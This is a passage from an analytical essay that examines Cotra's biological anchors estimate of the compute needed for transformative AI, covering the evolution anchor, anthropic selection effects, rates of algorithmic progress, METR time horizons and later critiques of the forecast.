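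One reply to Sempere started from how much compute would be available for simulating the environment. If the neurons take 10²⁵ FLOP for each simulated second, a developer could use another 4 × 10²⁴ on the environment without changing the order of magnitude. Spread over the Earth's surface, this is almost 10¹² FLOP/s for each 10-metre square, more than Minecraft needs. That might be plenty for a patch of ground with a few large animals on it. But each square would also hold an average of 200 million worms, leaving 4,000 FLOP/s for each worm. Giving every worm 10¹¹ FLOP/s for its surroundings would raise the simulation's total to 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

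Cotra expected simulating the environment to take less computation than simulating the animals. She noted that programs that play video games use roughly as much computation as the games themselves, and that an environment requiring as much computation as its animals would only double the total. Her comparison is reasonable for games that people designed to run on cheap computers, but it is disputed whether such a game could produce general intelligence.

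At the other extreme, the blogger Meandering Moose proposed simulating every molecule. He allowed one FLOP per second for each atom, with 10²⁸ atoms in each of 10¹⁰ people, and multiplied by a million to cover other life and the environment. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt thought one FLOP per second per atom was far too low, because atoms interact, but they also doubted that every atom in every person had mattered to the evolution of intelligence.

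Shulman and Bostrom thought the best environment for evolving intelligence was unlikely to closely resemble nature. A designer could instead set tests of abstract reasoning, without simulating weather or soil. Using robots in the real world would avoid the computation needed to simulate an environment, but robots operate in real time, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

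Ahuja and Schmidt originally set out to estimate the compute needed to simulate the environment. They spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest world in which intelligence might evolve and gave up, partly because they realised that the answer would no longer be based on what evolution had done. This is a serious problem for the upper bound. Cotra's count is attractive because it doesn't require judging which parts of natural history produced intelligence. A developer who chooses a simple world has to make that judgement, and if it is wrong, 10⁴¹ FLOP may produce nothing intelligent.

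### An estimate from the Earth's energy

Ege Erdil's *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* bases its total on energy, which avoids counting animals. As Ahuja and Schmidt describe it, Erdil treated the Earth as a computer that runs on about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, the energy that arrives from the Sun and leaves as heat. If erasing each bit took only the Landauer minimum at 3 kelvin, that energy could erase 10⁴⁷ bits a year.

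Erdil reduced this in four steps:

- two orders of magnitude because the Earth's surface is at about 300 degrees above absolute zero, and erasing a bit takes more energy at higher temperatures;
- two or three because a FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures;
- four or five because real systems use far more energy than the minimum;
- two or three because most of the Earth's energy plays no part in evolution.

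He arrived at 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. Alexander gives the same figure for the evolution anchor but describes it as the number of calculations in animal brains.

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer minimum with the efficiency of a human. They divided a person's energy use by the brain's FLOP/s, counting either the brain's energy alone or all the food the person eats. They assumed that the average joule reaching the Earth produces less computation than a joule used by a person, so either rate gives an upper bound. Their upper bounds are 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the brain's energy and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using food, and their best guesses are 9 × 10³⁷ and 2 × 10³⁷.

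These bounds are close to Cotra's total, but they depend on more than the conversion from energy to FLOP. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule. At that rate, the Earth's energy budget over a billion years, 4 × 10³³ joules, gives 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. The published bound is more than six orders of magnitude lower, so it depends on further deductions, presumably including one like Erdil's for energy that evolution did not use. Those deductions are guesses, so the bound is no more secure than an estimate based on counting worms.

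The method also does not answer Sempere's objection. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a process can take far more energy than the process itself, so the Earth's energy budget does not limit what a computer would need to simulate the Earth. They also call the conversion "weird" and say it is an open question whether evolution can sensibly be summed up in FLOP.

### What one success can show

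Even a perfect count of evolution's computation on Earth could be far below what it typically takes to evolve intelligence, because Earth may have been lucky. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. Either intelligence evolves on most planets with life, or it takes so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, anyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Because of this observation selection effect, they can't infer the likelihood from the fact that it evolved there.

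If intelligence evolves on a fraction p of planets like Earth, a developer who keeps re-running evolution until it works should expect to pay

cost of one run ÷ p

Dividing Cotra's total by a p of one in 10²⁰ gives 10⁶¹ FLOP. Nobody can observe p directly, so Erdil worried that the upper bound might be useless.

The size of the problem depends on how people should reason about their own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, they reason as though they were a random member of some group of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Every member of that group comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so our own evolution gives no evidence about p. Under the self-indication assumption, people also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If easy and hard evolution seemed equally likely at the start, easy evolution becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard evolution,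 because it produces that many times more planets with observers like us. This would preserve the bound, but it would also outweigh almost any biological evidence, which Shulman and Bostrom recognise many people will find objectionable.

Those who reject the self-indication assumption can still learn from traits that observers were not guaranteed to find. Suppose echolocation evolves on either 1 percent or 100 percent of planets like ours, and both figures initially seem equally likely. People could exist on a planet without echolocation, so finding it on Earth makes the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one.

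Shulman and Bostrom apply the same reasoning to clever animals outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses developed large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools, and one bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food from a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, show signs of empathy and a sense of number. If evolution reached this level several times from such a simple start, getting that far probably did not require extraordinary luck.

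Shulman's slides on the subject list three possibilities that remain open: human intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, the step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human may be very hard, or the common ancestor may, by luck, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. Eyes give a reason to take the last possibility seriously, because they evolved many times, but always with light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. We also cannot conclude much from human-level intelligence having evolved only once, since the first species to reach it may prevent others from following.

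The timing of evolution also limits how much luck was involved. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an example from the economist Robin Hanson. People have one hour to pick five locks, and we hear only from those who succeed. Some of the locks would normally take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours, but among the successes these all take about the same time on average, and the time left over is similar. By the same reasoning, since Earth has roughly a billion habitable years left, hard evolutionary steps should have been very roughly a billion years apart, which leaves room for only a few. With seven hard steps, only 21 percent of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth.

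The number of hard steps also affects how much computation it would take to repeat evolution's search. A reply to Erdil pointed out that one long search is more likely to succeed than many short ones with the same total time. If evolution has to complete N hard steps in order, the chance of completing them all rises with the Nth power of the time available. For ten steps, a run 100 times as long is 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely to succeed. Erdil estimated from Hanson's work on the absence of visible aliens that perhaps one planet in 10²⁰ produces a civilisation that spreads through space. One long run would then need about 20/N orders of magnitude more computation than Earth's history did. That is two orders of magnitude for ten steps, about seven for three, and 20 if there was only a single improbable step.

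Some of those steps may not matter to AI developers. The origin of life may have been hard, but nobody needs to repeat it to build an AI. Erdil also suggested that the change from apes to humans was too quick to be a hard step. On that view, no correction is needed if the important part of intelligence appeared in the last few million years. This argument works only if apes were the first animals that could take that step. If many earlier mammals or birds could have taken it, the lucky change may have taken hundreds of millions of years to occur.

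### How much of the search was waste

Other critics think 10⁴¹ FLOP is far too high. Natural selection favors animals that leave more offspring, and Shulman and Bostrom describe many ways this slows the evolution of intelligence. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature. Where life is short, an animal may die before it benefits from what it has learned. Much of selection acts on the contest between immune systems and parasites, and populations keep producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer breeding programs for intelligence could avoid all of this fairly easily. Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much compute this would save, but thought it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

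Cotra added that the size of a natural population depends on the available food and space, so populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need. Luck also has a large effect on which animals survive. A test less affected by luck would need fewer trials to show which of two brains was better.

A more basic reason to doubt that Cotra's total measures the search is that selection acts only on how many offspring an animal leaves. If every nematode had used ten times as many FLOP to find food and avoid danger in the same way, the anchor would rise to 10⁴², but the births, deaths and mutations would be the same. By contrast, the arithmetic of backpropagation is part of the search itself. The number of animals that have lived would be a more direct measure of evolution's trials, and Shulman and Bostrom mention a very rough estimate of 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ creatures. But a developer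 who simulated evolution would still have to pay for the brain activity in each trial, so the FLOP count is relevant to the cost of the simulation even if it is a poor measure of what the search achieved.

Cotra used existing AI to test how a FLOP of training compares with a FLOP of evolution. AlphaStar's training took as much computation as a hundredth of a second of evolution at 10²⁵ FLOP/s. If a FLOP of training achieved no more than a FLOP of evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like. Those animals could not have played the game AlphaStar plays, though it is the only one AlphaStar can play. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Hobbhahn thought evolutionary algorithms so inefficient that he would cut the evolution anchor's weight to 3 percent.

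### Whether the errors cancel

Cotra believed that developers could improve on evolution, which would lower her figure, but she left the middle of her estimate at 10⁴¹ FLOP, partly because she might have missed some of the computation. Examples include the cells that came before true neurons and the DNA of early animals, which could take more computation to simulate than their few neurons. She called leaving the estimate unchanged "an easy fudge".

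The errors would cancel only by coincidence. Estimates of the compute added by including the environment range from almost nothing to 19 orders of magnitude, and estimates of the compute saved by better selection range from 5 to 25 orders of magnitude.

The compute needed to simulate the environment and the compute wasted in the search are not independent, because the same knowledge reduces both. A developer who didn't know which parts of natural history mattered would have to copy the worms and their surroundings, and could need 10⁴⁸ FLOP or more. A developer who knew what to test for could use small populations in a simple world. If that reduced a baseline of 10⁴¹ FLOP by ten orders of magnitude, she would need 10³¹. Bad luck in the search could raise either figure.

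Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP is therefore not a safe upper bound for someone who has to repeat evolution blindly. It is probably much too high for real developers, who can use gradient descent and know that they are looking for intelligence, but that judgement comes from experience with machine learning, not from estimates of how many worms there were.

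## What AI systems built since 2020 say about the anchors

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 and about 5 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5, its main model of 2025. GPT-4.5, which came out between the two, took more than 10²⁶. Jared Kaplan, who led the scaling experiments that Cotra used, is now chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes Claude. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outsiders had typically overestimated the compute used to train them.

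His figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. He thought an early version of Fable might have used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A total of 10²⁶ FLOP equals a hundred lifetimes of brain computation by Cotra's estimate, but it is only a hundredth of her lowest median, the 10²⁸ FLOP of the lifetime anchor. Her medians are based on 2020 algorithms, however, and a FLOP of training now achieves more than it did then.

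### Converting to the algorithms of 2020

If the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of g each year, then

2020-equivalent compute = actual compute × g^(years since 2020)

The exponent makes the choice of g very important. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra assumed a gain of about 30 percent a year. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, a gain of roughly 1.7-fold a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers can work directly on a benchmark like AlexNet's, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative model.

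Epoch AI's later measurements, which Alexander used in that essay, put the gain at threefold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold. They gave each AI model a capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, and assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. Fitting this equation to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, put all the models on one scale, even those that had never taken the same test. With such a scale, researchers can ask how much compute it took to reach the same capability in different years.

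Here is what each rate implies for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026:

| Yearly gain | 2020-equivalent FLOP | Compared with the lifetime median (10²⁸) | Compared with the short-horizon median (10³¹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 5 × 10²⁶ | 20 times too small | 20,000 times too small |
| 1.7-fold | 2 × 10²⁷ | 4 times too small | 4,000 times too small |
| 3-fold | 7 × 10²⁸ | 7 times larger | 140 times too small |
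| 6-fold | 5 × 10³⁰ | 470 times larger | 2 times too small |

Depending on the yearly gain assumed, the same training run either falls short of the lifetime anchor or almost reaches the short-horizon one. The two recent estimates alone differ by a factor of 64 after six years. Under both, developers have passed the lifetime median, which requires a yearly gain of only 2.2-fold. Reaching the short-horizon median requires a yearly gain of 6.8-fold, or slightly less than sixfold if the run used Nesov's 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

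The highest defensible rate may be above sixfold a year. Some estimates based on the cost of reaching a given benchmark score are 16- to 26-fold a year, and the top of that range would put today's models at Cotra's medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. These estimates probably overstate the gain, because developers have increasingly trained models with the benchmarks in mind. But Kaplan's disclosure is a reason to favor a higher rate. If outsiders have overestimated the compute of recent models by more than that of older ones, algorithms have improved faster than their calculations show.

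Algorithmic progress may also have no single rate. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of Cotra's model in 2023, explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In an example with made-up numbers, switching from a dense network to mixture-of-experts makes a 10²⁰ FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times as efficient. A researcher who measured the gain on small models would underestimate it for large ones.

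Taken literally, the threefold conversion means that a network designed in 2020 could match a 2026 model if it were trained with 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but nobody has tried this. By Cotra's formula for data, the network would need about 190 trillion tokens, almost 13 times as many as Apertus was trained on, and it might stop improving long before it had used them all. This is Yudkowsky's old objection about reproducing new results with old methods, and it applies to every row of the table. Schneider-Joseph's objection in *Open Thread 422* to the comparisons with kidneys and leaves applies to the medians.

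### What the models of late 2026 can do

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives models tasks that skilled people have also done. A model's time horizon is how long those people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. Models now often finish software work that would take a skilled person more than a day, and they usually match or beat the people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

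AI systems are weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI is already speeding up AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup. The group, which includes Kokotajlo, now expects that at some point in 2027 a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. But AI has not yet changed the economy as the industrial revolution did, so nobody has observed how much compute a transformative model takes.

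METR's time horizon is easy to confuse with Cotra's effective horizon length. METR measures what a finished model can do, in hours of human work, while Cotra's quantity describes how long feedback takes during training. For example, a model trained only to predict the next token has an effective horizon of one token. If it can write a program that would take a person eight hours, its time horizon is at least eight hours.

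The short-horizon anchor predicts that about 10³¹ FLOP of training with quick feedback would be enough for AGI, and at the threefold rate developers are still 140 times short of that. Alexander argued in his retrospective that METR's results rule out this "seconds" anchor, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are not yet AGI. His argument confuses the length of tasks a model can do with how quickly it gets feedback in training. It would work if the anchor had predicted AGI as soon as models mastered short tasks, but the anchor made no such prediction.

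If anything, METR's results favour short effective horizons, because models trained mostly on predicting text and on problems that a computer can check can now do a day's work. But the models' weakness at judgement fits Cotra's case for long horizons. As Newsroom America explains, reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. If models keep getting better at such choices without slow feedback in training, the long-horizon anchor will look much too high.

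### Alexander's verdict and the replies

In February 2026, Alexander judged that most of Cotra's model had held up. Her forecasts of how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper were close. Her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which she had said she researched less than any other main part of the model. Compute grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improved threefold a year, for total growth of 10.7-fold a year. She had expected a total of 3.6-fold.

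Correcting this error changes the forecast greatly. Growth of 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3 reaches the medium-horizon median around 2031. John Crox, who checked Davidson's version of the model against Epoch AI's data, got 2030 for AGI. The choice of anchors matters much less. Alexander found that using only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same answer as using all the anchors, because the high and low ones cancel out.

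Kaplan's disclosure ten months later complicates Alexander's claim that "improvement in AI since 2020 really has come from compute". A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is only about 320 times the size of GPT-3's, which is growth of 2.6-fold a year. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would have led to a run of 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Over the same six years, algorithms contributed a factor of about 730 at the threefold annual rate and 47,000 at the sixfold rate. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, although he still considered compute perhaps the most important resource for research. These figures fit Yudkowsky's 2021 argument that the compute AGI requires depends on what engineers know better than they fit the view that most of the progress came from more compute.

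One critic of Alexander's essay disputed his view that no new paradigm had appeared, citing models that reason at length before they answer. The critic noted that each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, while GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4. Developers had found that they could also make models more capable by using more computation when the models run.

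The measurements support the critic's claim about the size of the effect. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four metrics and attributed it to reasoning models. Kaplan's data also show that ability depends on more than the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at prediction after that stage but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's reasoning model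 o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

Whether this counts as a new paradigm depends partly on how forecasters measure progress. They calculate algorithmic progress from the compute needed to reach a given performance, so any discovery, however novel, raises the rate they report. Alexander knew about the 2024 change and thought it too small to matter across a dozen orders of magnitude. Another participant in the dispute thought reasoning had given developers about two years of progress at almost no cost, but that it would soon cost more than hiring people and so could not replace larger training runs for long. Even if both are right about the size of the change, Cotra's model could account for it only through the rate of algorithmic progress, the parameter she got most wrong.

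The critic also objected to the claim that the anchors cancel out. An economist might forecast growth of 2.5 percent, with a 10 percent chance that the Second Coming ends all economic activity and a 10 percent chance that aliens bring unlimited wealth. The extremes may cancel, but a prime minister who saw them would also doubt the 2.5 percent, since the same person produced it. The critic thought an anchor that consisted mostly of worms was a similar reason to doubt the rest of the forecast.

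This criticism is too harsh on the evolution anchor, which Cotra used largely as an upper bound, and an upper bound can reasonably be very high. The criticism is stronger against the averaging. Errors in a chain of rough guesses tend to offset each other only if each guess has some connection to the right answer. Five independent guesses, each off by a factor of two, will typically give a result within a factor of five. If one of the five has nothing to do with the answer, more care with the other four won't correct the result.

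Yudkowsky's later comments were mostly about how the forecast had affected people's decisions. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he argued that Open Philanthropy had reached its long timelines by invalid reasoning and had promoted them at the expense of better ones. He did not accept the defense that it had allowed a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2036. He compared that defense to a passenger in an expensive suit on a sinking ship announcing that his analysis allows a 10 percent chance of sinking within the week.

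People who replied to him gave the forecast a limited defence. One called biological anchors a bad way to predict timelines, but better than the others people had tried. This commenter would have trusted the method more if someone had specified which measures of nature and technology to compare, added more examples, and repeated the comparisons for 1950 and 2000 to see whether the gap stays constant. He also wanted a reason for matching the size of a brain to the size of a network instead of a brain's lifetime computation to training compute. Cotra's weights depend heavily on that choice because they strongly favour the neural network anchors over the lifetime anchor.

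In another reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a commenter doubted that Cotra's timelines had clearly aged worse than Yudkowsky's. Comparing medians exaggerates the difference. Cotra gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031. If it arrives by then, a forecaster who had said 40 percent will have given it four times as much probability, a real advantage but about the same as that from correctly calling two coin tosses. Yudkowsky was right that her dates were too late, but so far he has been wrong about how soon GPT-style networks would stop improving.

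### Whether success at these levels would confirm the comparison

Suppose transformative AI arrives in 2027 from a training run of about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next very large model. After seven years of progress, that run would be equivalent to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2020 terms if progress is threefold a year, or 4 × 10³² if it is sixfold. Both figures are within a factor of 50 of the short-horizon median, so people would naturally conclude that the anchor had worked.

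Almost any result would have been close to one of Cotra's anchors. Their six medians run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, and every value between 10²⁶ and 10⁴³ is within a factor of 100 of at least one of them. Within a factor of ten, the medians still cover 11 of the 15 orders of magnitude from 10²⁷ to 10⁴². A standard stricter than this would make little sense, because the conversion to 2020 algorithms is uncertain by a factor of 64 or more.

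A forecaster also has some freedom in what to compare. If she ignores algorithmic progress, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a hundred times the raw lifetime total. If she adjusts for algorithmic progress of threefold a year, the same run is seven times the adjusted lifetime median, and at sixfold a year it is half the short-horizon median. She could present any of these results as a success for the anchors, but they support different ideas about how a brain corresponds to a training run.

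Cotra's probabilities provide a fairer test than her medians because they show which results she considered likely. Half of the lifetime anchor's probability lies above 10²⁸ FLOP and half of the short-horizon anchor's lies below 10³¹, so together they put at most 12.5 percent between those two figures. The tails of the other anchors add some more. Spreading probability evenly over the 17 orders of magnitude from one lifetime's computation to the whole of evolution's would put 18 percent there. If training transformative AI took an amount of compute between the two figures, that would therefore be little evidence for the detailed anchors over an even spread. It would be better evidence for the range itself, whose ends come from biology.

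The models also seem quite different from the one Cotra described. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters for each token. Cotra's brain-sized network has 3 × 10¹⁴, almost 700 times as many. At four tokens per subjective second, a model of Nesov's size performs about 4 × 10¹² FLOP per subjective second, which is 2,500 times less than Cotra assumed and below the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. Reasoning models may use considerably more on a hard problem because they produce many intermediate tokens. If Nesov is roughly right, developers have made a lot of progress with networks much smaller than a brain. A match between their training totals and a neural network anchor would then be partly a coincidence, because the anchor's total is calculated for a network that nobody built.

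Cotra's anchors can be reconciled with AI systems' failures as easily as with their successes. Cotra had moved the lifetime anchor far above an actual lifetime's computation, so GPT-3's failure to transform the economy did not count against it. If models trained with the equivalent of 10³¹ FLOP also fall short, a forecaster can shift probability to the medium-horizon anchor, and later to the long-horizon one. Only a failure beyond 10⁴¹ FLOP would rule out all the anchors, and Cotra had assigned a 10 percent probability to that possibility.
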